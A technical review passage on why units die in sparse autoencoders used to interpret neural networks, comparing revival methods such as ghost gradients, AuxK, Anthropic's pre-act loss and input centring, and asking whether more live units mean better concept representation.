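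A large offset would make resampled units all start with nearly the same weights. If γ is 15, for example, two typical inputs have a cosine similarity of about γ²/(γ² + 1), or 0.996. Unless c had already absorbed the mean, the resampled units would also fire on every input.

### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic described a replacement for resampling called ghost grads, or ghost gradients. It counts a unit as dead after 2 million tokens of silence and adds a second loss, in which only the dead units take part:

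1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction and the residual r.
2. Run the dead units by themselves, with the exponential function e^p in place of ReLU.
3. Rescale their combined output to half the length of r.
4. Compute the squared error between r and the rescaled output.
5. Rescale this error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The gradient calculation treats the scale factors in steps 3 and 5 as constants.

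The exponential is positive and increasing everywhere, so even a unit with a pre-activation of −5 receives a gradient. Because the dead units' combined output is only half as long as the residual, the error usually falls if their outputs grow, which can happen only if their pre-activations rise towards zero.

With a single dead unit, the gradient has a simple form. Let v be its decoder vector, with length 1, and θ the angle between v and r. The rescaled output is ½‖r‖v, and the gradient of the step 4 error on the unit's pre-activation is

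−‖r‖²(cos θ − ½)

The pre-activation therefore rises only if v points within 60° of the residual. At larger angles it falls, but the gradient on v also turns v towards the residual. The formula does not include the pre-activation, so a unit with a pre-activation of −50 gets the same push as one at −5.

With several dead units, it does matter how far each pre-activation p is below zero, because each unit contributes in proportion to e^p. A unit at p = −6 contributes less than 1% as much as one at p = −1. Adam partly reduces this difference by scaling each parameter's step relative to the size of its recent gradients, but units with p near zero should still tend to revive first.

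Anthropic found that ghost gradients left very few dead units, often none. With the same number of live units, these autoencoders performed at least as well as those trained with resampling. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for training. Anthropic considered this worthwhile for very large autoencoders, in which more than half the units could be dead even with resampling. When resampling leaves half the units dead, the two methods use about the same compute per live unit.

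The 2-million-token window is much shorter than the one for resampling. A unit that fires once in a million tokens would count as dead about 14% of the time. This mistake matters less than it would in resampling, because the unit keeps its weights and only receives an extra gradient.

In March 2024, Anthropic reported that several of its earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements after bug fixes and other changes to training. A note on the original description of ghost gradients refers readers to that update.

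### AuxK

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of training dead units on the residual but made it much cheaper. On each input, AuxK selects the dead units with the largest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct what the live units missed:

e = x − x̂

ê = the sum of zᵢvᵢ over the k_aux selected dead units

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

A unit counts as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. The coefficient α is typically 1/32. For k_aux, Gao and colleagues choose a power of two close to half the number of input dimensions, such as 512 for GPT-2's 768. They report that training is not very sensitive to either α or k_aux.

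AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute, because training already computes all the pre-activations for the main loss. The size of the residual changes during training, so Gao and colleagues normalise the extra loss separately for each token. In their largest runs, the extra loss was very occasionally not a valid number, and they set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reduce the extra loss when fewer than k_aux units are dead, multiplying it by the number of dead units divided by k_aux. They use a k_aux of 384 for inputs with 768 dimensions, so with 38 dead units, the extra loss has about a tenth of its full weight. Without this reduction, the loss would train a handful of units at full weight to reconstruct the entire residual.

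AuxK trains a dead unit to supply something missing from the reconstruction, but the unit becomes live only if its pre-activation also reaches the top k on some input. If the missing part has a size of 2 and the 64th-largest activation is 3, the unit stays out of a code with k = 64. A smaller k raises that cutoff, which may be why the sparser autoencoders of MacMillan and Ouellette, who used AuxK, recovered so slowly.

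The 10-million-token window also discourages extremely low firing rates, because a unit that fires less than once per window keeps qualifying for the extra gradient. Gao and colleagues' histograms of firing rates had a single peak, without the separate ultralow cluster that Bricken and colleagues saw. But they sampled only 15 million tokens, in which a unit that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire once or twice, so the histograms provide little evidence about rates that low.

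### How well AuxK works

Gao and colleagues saw the 90% death rate without countermeasures in GPT-2 autoencoders with 2 million units, of which up to 32 could be active on each input. Combining AuxK with an encoder that starts as a copy of the decoder produced most of the improvement. With either method or both, the number of dead units rose sharply early in training and then generally fell.

*Explanations that Transfer* makes a more recent comparison by adding AuxK to its 9,216-unit autoencoders for Gemini embeddings. It applies AuxK to any unit that has not activated during a full pass through the training data. Each figure is an average over three runs.

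| k | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) |

The small counts have relatively large uncertainties. For k = 64 with AuxK, the 95% interval is 38 ± 116. But counts cannot be negative, and the three runs averaged 38, so no run can have had more than 114 dead units. The improvement is therefore clear, although its exact size is not. The smaller k produced more dead units without AuxK and fewer with it, but the intervals with AuxK overlap, so the reversal may be chance.

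These autoencoders initialize c to the geometric median, so they avoid the offset problem that AuxK handles worst. In the worst cases among the models Simon and colleagues tested, AuxK left at least 75% of units dead, because it gives no gradient to units whose pre-activations are always negative.

### Why Anthropic stopped reviving units

By April 2024, Anthropic no longer used resampling or ghost gradients. Its new training recipe left fewer than 1% of units dead, and adding either method did not lower the loss further. The earlier recipe had sometimes produced many nearly identical units as well as dead ones.

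The new recipe made several changes at once:

- The sparsity penalty became λ(z₁‖v₁‖ + … + zₙ‖vₙ‖), and the decoder vectors could have any length.
- The encoder started as a copy of the decoder, with random decoder vectors of a fixed length, usually about 0.1.
- The penalty coefficient λ rose from zero over the first 5% of training.
- The learning rate fell to zero over the last 20%.
- A limit on the size of the gradient prevented very large steps.

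Anthropic believed that the new penalty mattered most, but it was trying to lower the loss, not the number of dead units.

The copied encoder has a plausible effect on survival. Take a unit with decoder vector v of length 1 and activation h on an input x, and ignore the other units for the moment. The gradient of the reconstruction error on h is

−2(v·x) + 2h

Let v be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the unit fires with h = 0.5. A unit whose encoder points in the same direction as v fires on inputs such as (3, 4), where v·x is 5. The gradient is then −9, so training strengthens the unit. A unit with an unrelated encoder may fire on (4, −3), where v·x is 0. The gradient is then +1, so training weakens the unit. Across many inputs, v·x for an unrelated encoder is positive about as often as it is negative, so on average training pushes the unit towards not firing.

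The same initialisation is harder to get right in wider autoencoders. Suppose an input has m numbers, half of the n units fire on it, and all encoder and decoder vectors have length s. The first reconstruction is then about s²n/(2m) times the input. With s = 0.1, m = 512 and n = 131,072, it is 1.3 times the input, which is slightly too large. With a million units, it would be about ten times the input, and the gradient would push nearly every active unit down at once.

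Anthropic noticed that the initial error grew with the number of units and warned that this might cause problems in very wide autoencoders. It set s by hand to values from 0.05 to 1, so the calculation does not show what happened in any particular run.

OpenAI's experience supports parts of the recipe. For their ReLU comparisons on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues replaced resampling with the gradual rise in λ and adopted the new form of the penalty. These autoencoders generally had few dead units, about as many as or fewer than the TopK autoencoders with AuxK.

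In April 2024, Anthropic wrote that it could train autoencoders with several million units "without issues". But about a third of the units were dead in the 4-million-unit autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet that year. Dropping revival was reasonable given the results from smaller models, but those results did not hold for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### A penalty on inactive units

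In January 2025, Anthropic published a new recipe that again gave inactive units a gradient. It uses JumpReLU, with thresholds θᵢ, and adds what Anthropic calls the pre-act loss:

L_P = λ_P × [max(0, θ₁ − p₁)‖v₁‖ + … + max(0, θₙ − pₙ)‖vₙ‖]

The coefficient λ_P is 3 × 10⁻⁶. A unit adds to this loss only when it is below its threshold, in proportion to its distance from the threshold. Anthropic described the loss as "extremely helpful in reducing dead features" but gave no counts of dead features.

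The published formula has the activation zᵢ where this one has pᵢ, which seems to be a mistake. An inactive unit's activation is always zero, so the published version could lower the unit's threshold but not raise its pre-activation. Because the threshold is always positive, lowering it would never activate a unit whose pre-activation is negative on every input. The name of the loss also suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation.

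This penalty applies to every inactive unit on every input, so unlike the earlier methods, it needs no window or definition of a dead unit. This is also why its coefficient, λ_P, has to be so small. For a unit with a decoder vector of length 1 that fires on one input in 100,000, the upward push on its pre-activation adds up to about 0.3 over 100,000 inputs, the same as the reconstruction gradient from a single input with v·r = 0.15. If λ_P were 1, the total would be nearly 100,000 and would overwhelm the rest of the loss.

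The penalty adds little compute because the pre-activations are already available. Its weakness is that it doesn't depend on what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For each input on which a unit is inactive, the penalty moves the unit's encoder weights slightly towards that input, so a dead unit's weights move towards the average input. This only brings the unit back above its threshold, and training on the ordinary loss then has to make it useful.

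This could be an advantage when the offset is large. In the earlier example with 768 numbers, the first is always 1,000, so a unit with a weight of −0.036 on it has a pre-activation of about −36. If Adam raises that weight by 0.001 per step, the pre-activation rises by 1 per step and reaches zero in about 36 steps. At the same rate, the shared bias c would take about a million steps to cover the mean.

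But the varying part of the pre-activation has a standard deviation of only about 1 in this example, so a unit that moves this fast could easily overshoot and end up always on. Anthropic used the recipe on language models, where offsets tend to be small, and the recipe's starting biases already cancel each unit's constant part. The arithmetic therefore still needs testing on a model such as AlphaFold3.

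The 2025 recipe also changes the encoder's initialisation to the decoder multiplied by m/n, which would cancel the growth with n in the calculation above. The sparsity coefficient now rises throughout training instead of only over the first 5%. As with the 2024 recipe, Anthropic did not test every choice separately, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

Outside users have since added the recipe to open-source training software. They found it far easier to train with than the original JumpReLU method, which could take more than a billion tokens to respond to changes in the sparsity setting. It also worked on small artificial datasets. The users compared sparsity and accuracy but did not report how many units died, so their tests do not confirm Anthropic's claim about dead units.

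The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* describes a simpler variant of the penalty that also works with ReLU and TopK. It takes the average pre-activation of the units that did not fire on the current batch, multiplies it by a coefficient between 0.0001 and 0.001, and subtracts the result from the loss, so that lowering the loss raises those pre-activations.

One batch is a very short window, so the upward push also reaches units that fire rarely. With 4,096 inputs per batch, a unit that fires once in 10,000 inputs is silent, and gets the push, in about two thirds of batches. The guide warns that too large a multiple can produce units that fire only because doing so reduces the extra loss. It suggests reducing the multiple to zero once the share of active units has stabilised.

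### Optimisers, learning rates and a falling k

Other changes to training make units less likely to die. Bricken and colleagues saw more dead units with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and very long training, and the choice of optimiser also mattered.

SparseAdam updates a unit only when that unit has a gradient, which protects units that fire rarely but does not revive units that are already dead.

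SparseAdam probably contributed much of the gain in Wang and colleagues' million-unit autoencoder, where Active Subspace Initialization alone left many units dead. It would add little to Anthropic's 2025 penalty, which already gives every inactive unit a gradient on every step.

Lower learning rates also seem to help. Gao and colleagues noticed, without testing it formally, that the number of dead units fell when they reduced an autoencoder's learning rate partway through training. They also found that the highest learning rate at which training converges is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of units. Quadrupling the number of units therefore halves this maximum, so a rate that works for a narrow autoencoder can be too high for a wide one.

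Some practitioners report fewer dead units with Muon and Signum, two alternatives to Adam, and with a k that starts large and falls steadily. They have not published controlled comparisons. Lowering k during training goes back to Makhzani and Frey's first TopK autoencoder.

The formula for deaths at initialisation suggests what a falling k can do. For 8,192 units and an offset of 5:

| Starting k | Dead at initialisation |
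|---|---|
| 64 | 94% |
| 1,024 | 62% |
| 4,096 | 20% |

A large starting k gives most units a gradient while they still have random weights. The remaining 20% have negative pre-activations on every input, so no value of k can give them a gradient. The formula also doesn't predict how many of the other units survive once k has fallen. Lowering k during training can also conflict with other remedies, as it did with Active Subspace Initialization.

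*Aligned Training* (2026) reports another way to prevent units from dying, by restricting the weights during training. About 20% of units were dead in ordinary ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 units. With the restriction, the share was close to zero on both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, without resampling or an extra loss. The paper reports the same effect for TopK autoencoders with 65,000 units. Pythia and Gemma are language models, so these results don't show how the method handles a large offset.

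### Which method reaches which units

A method that works well on one autoencoder can fail on another whose units are dead for a different reason. The entries below for AuxK, centring and whitening are based on Simon and colleagues' experiments, while most of the others are inferred from how the methods work. None of these methods can make a unit useful if the data contain nothing more for it to represent.

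| Method | Negative on every input | Positive, but never in the top k | Falls silent during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Yes, but new units are near-copies if the offset is large | Yes | Yes, until the last round |
| Ghost gradients | Yes, probably those nearest zero first | Probably; designed for ReLU | Yes |
| AuxK | Mostly no | Yes, if what is missing is large enough | Prevents many deaths at moderate offsets |
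| Penalty on inactive units | Yes in principle; no published test at large offsets | Not applicable to JumpReLU | Yes |
| Encoder copied from decoder, gradual rise in λ | No | Helps alongside AuxK | Makes deaths less likely |
| SparseAdam or a lower learning rate | No | No | Makes deaths less likely |
| Falling k | No | Yes, early in training | Unclear |
| Centring the inputs | Yes, if an offset is the cause | Yes, if an offset is the cause | Prevents deaths linked to the offset |
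| Whitening the inputs | Yes, because it includes centring | Yes, including when the data vary in few directions | Not established |

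## Does a code with more live units represent the data better?

Reviving dead units is worth the effort only if the revived units improve the code. Dead units do waste computation, because the encoder calculates every unit's pre-activation on every input. By the end of Templeton and colleagues' largest run, about 65% of those calculations were for dead units.

Simon and colleagues describe a more serious harm. If most units are dead, each live unit has to compensate and may end up representing several concepts. That would bring back the superposition that the autoencoder was supposed to undo. Researchers also can't choose a dictionary size if they can't predict how many units will die. At the death rates on ESM3, a dictionary of 8,192 units has fewer than 1,640 live units on some early layers but more than 6,550 on some later ones.

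The opposing argument is that the autoencoder's hidden layer may be wider than the data requires. Nobody knows in advance how many concepts the model layer being studied contains, so it is reasonable to start with too many units and expect some to be left over. Deleting the leftover units after training doesn't change the reconstructions. Anthropic's finding that reviving dead units no longer lowered the loss fits this view, although under 1% of the units in those runs were dead, so there was little to gain.

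But this shows only that dead units are useless with their present weights. To find out whether better weights would make them useful, researchers have to make them active again and check whether the code represents more of the data.

### Protein concepts and known directions

Simon and colleagues did this for a middle layer of ESM3, using centring to prevent units from dying. They took 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. For each unit and each concept, they trained a simple classifier to predict the concept from that unit's activation. A concept counted as captured if the classifier for at least one unit had an F1 score above 0.7. Each autoencoder had 16 active units per input.

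| Units | Concepts captured, not centred | Concepts captured, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Quadrupling the width without centring added 12 concepts, while centring the smallest autoencoder added 39. Simon and colleagues chose the concepts from a list of 833 because units trained on a related model, ESM2, had already predicted them at least moderately well, so they were not a random sample.

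The number of live units may not explain the whole gain. In a similar run with 64 active units per input, the uncentred autoencoder with 8,192 units had about 1,400 live ones. If the number was similar here, the smallest centred autoencoder had at most about 1.5 times as many live units, yet it captured 27 more concepts. Capturing another 27 took a centred autoencoder with four times as many units. Centring therefore probably improved the live units as well as increasing their number, though the comparison is rough because the two runs used different numbers of active units per input.

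In Simon and colleagues' artificial data, the 100 true directions are known. They trained autoencoders with 100 units at an offset of 40. For each true direction, they found the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. The average was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. A hundred random vectors in 50 dimensions would average about 0.35, so the uncentred autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the true directions. However, no dead unit could be harmless in this test, because there are exactly as many units as directions.

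Another of their measures shows how the live count can overstate an improvement. They used a separate model to score how similar each unit's most strongly activating inputs were to one another. On ESM3, centring raised the number of live units roughly sixfold, from about 1,400 to nearly all 8,192, but the number scoring above 0.5 only doubled. Only about 5,000 units scored above zero, so about 3,000 were live without any measurable similarity among the inputs that activated them most.

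An autoencoder with fewer dead units can represent the data worse. In the clearest example, LayerNorm reduced the share of dead units on ESM3 from about 75% to about 20%, but the autoencoder captured fewer biological concepts than the one with 75% dead. LayerNorm subtracts the average of each input's own entries and divides by their standard deviation. This changes the data that the autoencoder has to reconstruct, which may be why it did worse.

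### Game-playing agents with few live units

Much of Norton's work on dead units concerns agents that learn Atari games. In his agents, an encoder with fixed random weights turns each screen into 3,136 numbers, which go into a trained layer of 64 ReLU units. Five of his earlier Pong agents finished with only 3 to 8 live units in that layer but still played at expert level, scoring between +16.3 and +20.1 on a scale from −21 to +21.

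Agents with a fixed encoder needed at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent whose encoder was also trained. In newer runs of 50 million steps, agents with 3 to 6 live units never reached a score of 18. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 units were live at the end, and every agent reached 18 within 5 million steps.

Subtracting the average screen changes both the offset and the number of live units, so this experiment can't show which change sped up learning. Norton also kept more units alive by dividing the learning rate of that one layer by 49. In Breakout, 36 to 46 units then stayed alive, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate. But every agent with the lower rate had a lower average training score than every agent at the usual rate. A smaller learning rate may slow learning directly, so the extra units may have helped,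 but not enough to make up for it.

In other results, too, more live units did not always mean better performance. Subtracting the average screen in Breakout raised the number of live units to between 30 and 37 without clearly changing the average score, although the agents reached a score of 10 three to five times sooner. In image classifiers, a larger offset reduced the median number of live units from 58 to 19 out of 64, while median accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.4%.

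In a side study that suggests the opposite, Norton trained 420 small networks of different widths on 600 handwritten digits. The number of live units predicted the networks' error better than layer width did (an R² of 0.69 against 0.59, both on logarithmic scales). We would expect this if a network with dead units behaves like a narrower one.

A count of live units is also misleading if the network doesn't depend on those units. Norton tested this by setting units' outputs to zero in trained agents and letting the agents play again. This should ruin the score if the units are live and barely affect it if they are dead. A unit that never fires already outputs zero, so zeroing it has no effect. But Norton's main rule counts a unit as dead if it fires on fewer than 1% of screens, so zeroing some of his dead units could still affect the score.

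The agents passed the test in the first Breakout experiments and barely passed it in Space Invaders. Agents failed it in three experiments: at one offset level in a Breakout follow-up, in an older experiment with a trained encoder, and in one that varied the width of the layer. Norton did not run the test on the newer Pong agents or those with the reduced learning rate, so it is unknown whether their extra live units contributed to play.

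These results apply only partly to autoencoders. A few numbers per screen can be enough for a Pong agent to choose a move, but an autoencoder has to reproduce its whole input. With only three live units, its reconstructions could vary in at most three directions. Interpretability researchers also care most about whether each unit represents a single concept, and an agent's score doesn't depend on that.

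Here too, it is hard to separate the effect of having fewer live units from the effect of whatever killed the others. An offset or a large training step can harm learning in other ways besides killing units. Simon and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these effects, because centring removed both the offset and the dead units.

### Every unit live, every unit mixed

An autoencoder can use all its units and still learn the wrong concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, traced one such failure to an L0 below the number of concepts in a typical input.

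In a small example, a sparse autoencoder has one unit for each of two concepts, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A TopK rule allows only one active unit per input, the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder, and all the biases are zero. Of every 100 inputs, 60 contain neither concept, 32 contain exactly one and 8 contain both. If each unit matches its concept exactly, the autoencoder reconstructs everything except the 8 inputs with both concepts. It misses one concept on each of those, so the total squared error is 8.

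Tilting the decoder vectors towards each other, to about (0.97, 0.23) and (0.23, 0.97), reduces the error on each input with both concepts from 1 to about 0.55, but adds an error of about 0.05 to each input with one concept. The total error falls to about 6.1. Both units are still live, but each now represents a mixture of the two concepts. Training favours the mixtures because they give a lower error.

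Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained autoencoders. One of their artificial datasets had 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true directions. With an L0 of 5, every unit mixed concepts, but the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 that the true directions gave at the same L0. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, although many units remained correct.

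In a smaller dataset with a true L0 of 2, lowering the autoencoder's L0 to 1.8 was enough to make its units mix concepts, even when training started from the correct solution. Concepts that tend to occur together leaked into each other's units, and those that tend to exclude each other did so with a negative sign. For example, the researchers suggest that a unit for French poetry might contain a negative Harry Potter component.

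Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect sign of mixing because the true concepts of a language model are unknown. A unit for one concept should have a decoder vector that is nearly perpendicular to most inputs, while a mixture will partly match many of them. In autoencoders with 32,768 units, trained on the small language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, these partial matches increased sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that relied on only a few units also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low.

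The best L0 may differ between units. On one Gemma layer, some units seemed to represent single concepts more cleanly at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

Raising L0 often leaves fewer units dead, so a code with a higher L0 may be better because its units mix concepts less, and not because more of them are live. Similarly, a method that revives units and lowers the reconstruction error at a fixed L0 may have learned mixtures of concepts that reconstruct the data better, rather than units that match the true concepts more closely.

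A very high L0 brings a different problem, because an autoencoder can then do well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on nearly every input, as PCA does. Gao and colleagues point out that this can happen as k approaches the number of input dimensions. On GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, they began to see it at a k of about 256, and it was pronounced at 512. They also found, informally, that the units were noticeably less interpretable. The reconstruction error depended much less on the total number of units, as one would expect if a small group of them accounted for most of the reconstruction.

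### Are always-on units a defect?

Some units fire very often even at ordinary levels of sparsity. In an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that average interpretability scores can hide these units. In the earlier example with 40 always-on units out of 1,000 and an L0 of 50, those 40 make up about 4% of a random sample of units, but 80% of the units active on any input. Even if none of them were interpretable, the average score would hardly change.

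*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025) modifies the sparsity penalty to discourage units that fire often. A reader objected in the comments that these units might be the axes of a real multidimensional structure. Splitting them into units that fire less often could then raise interpretability scores while making the code less faithful to the model.

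Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether frequent units, which they define as firing on more than 10% of tokens, come from training or from the data. They trained an autoencoder on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions its frequent units covered from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no frequent units. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary units, the new autoencoder learned frequent units again. The frequent units therefore come from the activations rather than from training, at least on this layer.

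Many of the frequent units came in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. Activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two units to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the rest, each unit can fire on up to half of the tokens.

Some of these units tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. Others were related to the first letter of the next token, or to how uncertain the language model was about that token. Position matters for every token, so it makes sense for a model to always represent it. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequent units, and they suspect that some are noisy combinations of rarer concepts.

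Anthropic had often assumed that such units were noise, but it reached a similar view in April 2025. Its researchers examined the ten most frequently active units in a 30-million-unit network of a related type, which predicts the outputs of a language model's MLP blocks. They found plausible meanings for six. They were surprised to find any interpretable frequent units, because they had expected training with so many units to split common concepts into rarer ones.

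Even when the structure is real, the individual units may be partly arbitrary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, found that the frequently active units covered the same space in autoencoders trained from different random starts, but the units themselves differed. Different sets of axes can describe the same space equally well, so a single frequently active unit may have no clear meaning even though the group does.

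A sparse code may be the wrong place for anything that is always present in a language model's activations. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a small, dense linear path with 24 dimensions alongside a sparse autoencoder. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the number of frequently active units by up to 84%. Classifiers based on a few of the sparse units also became more accurate at the same L0.

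The linear path carried information that the language model needs. Removing the linear path's part of the activations multiplied the model's cross-entropy, a measure of its prediction error, by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which cover nearly the same directions, multiplied it by only 2.8. Deng and colleagues then silenced the 787 sparse units most closely aligned with the linear path's part, which multiplied the cross-entropy by only 2.9. They conclude that ordinary sparse autoencoders spread this information redundantly over many units, all of which count as live.
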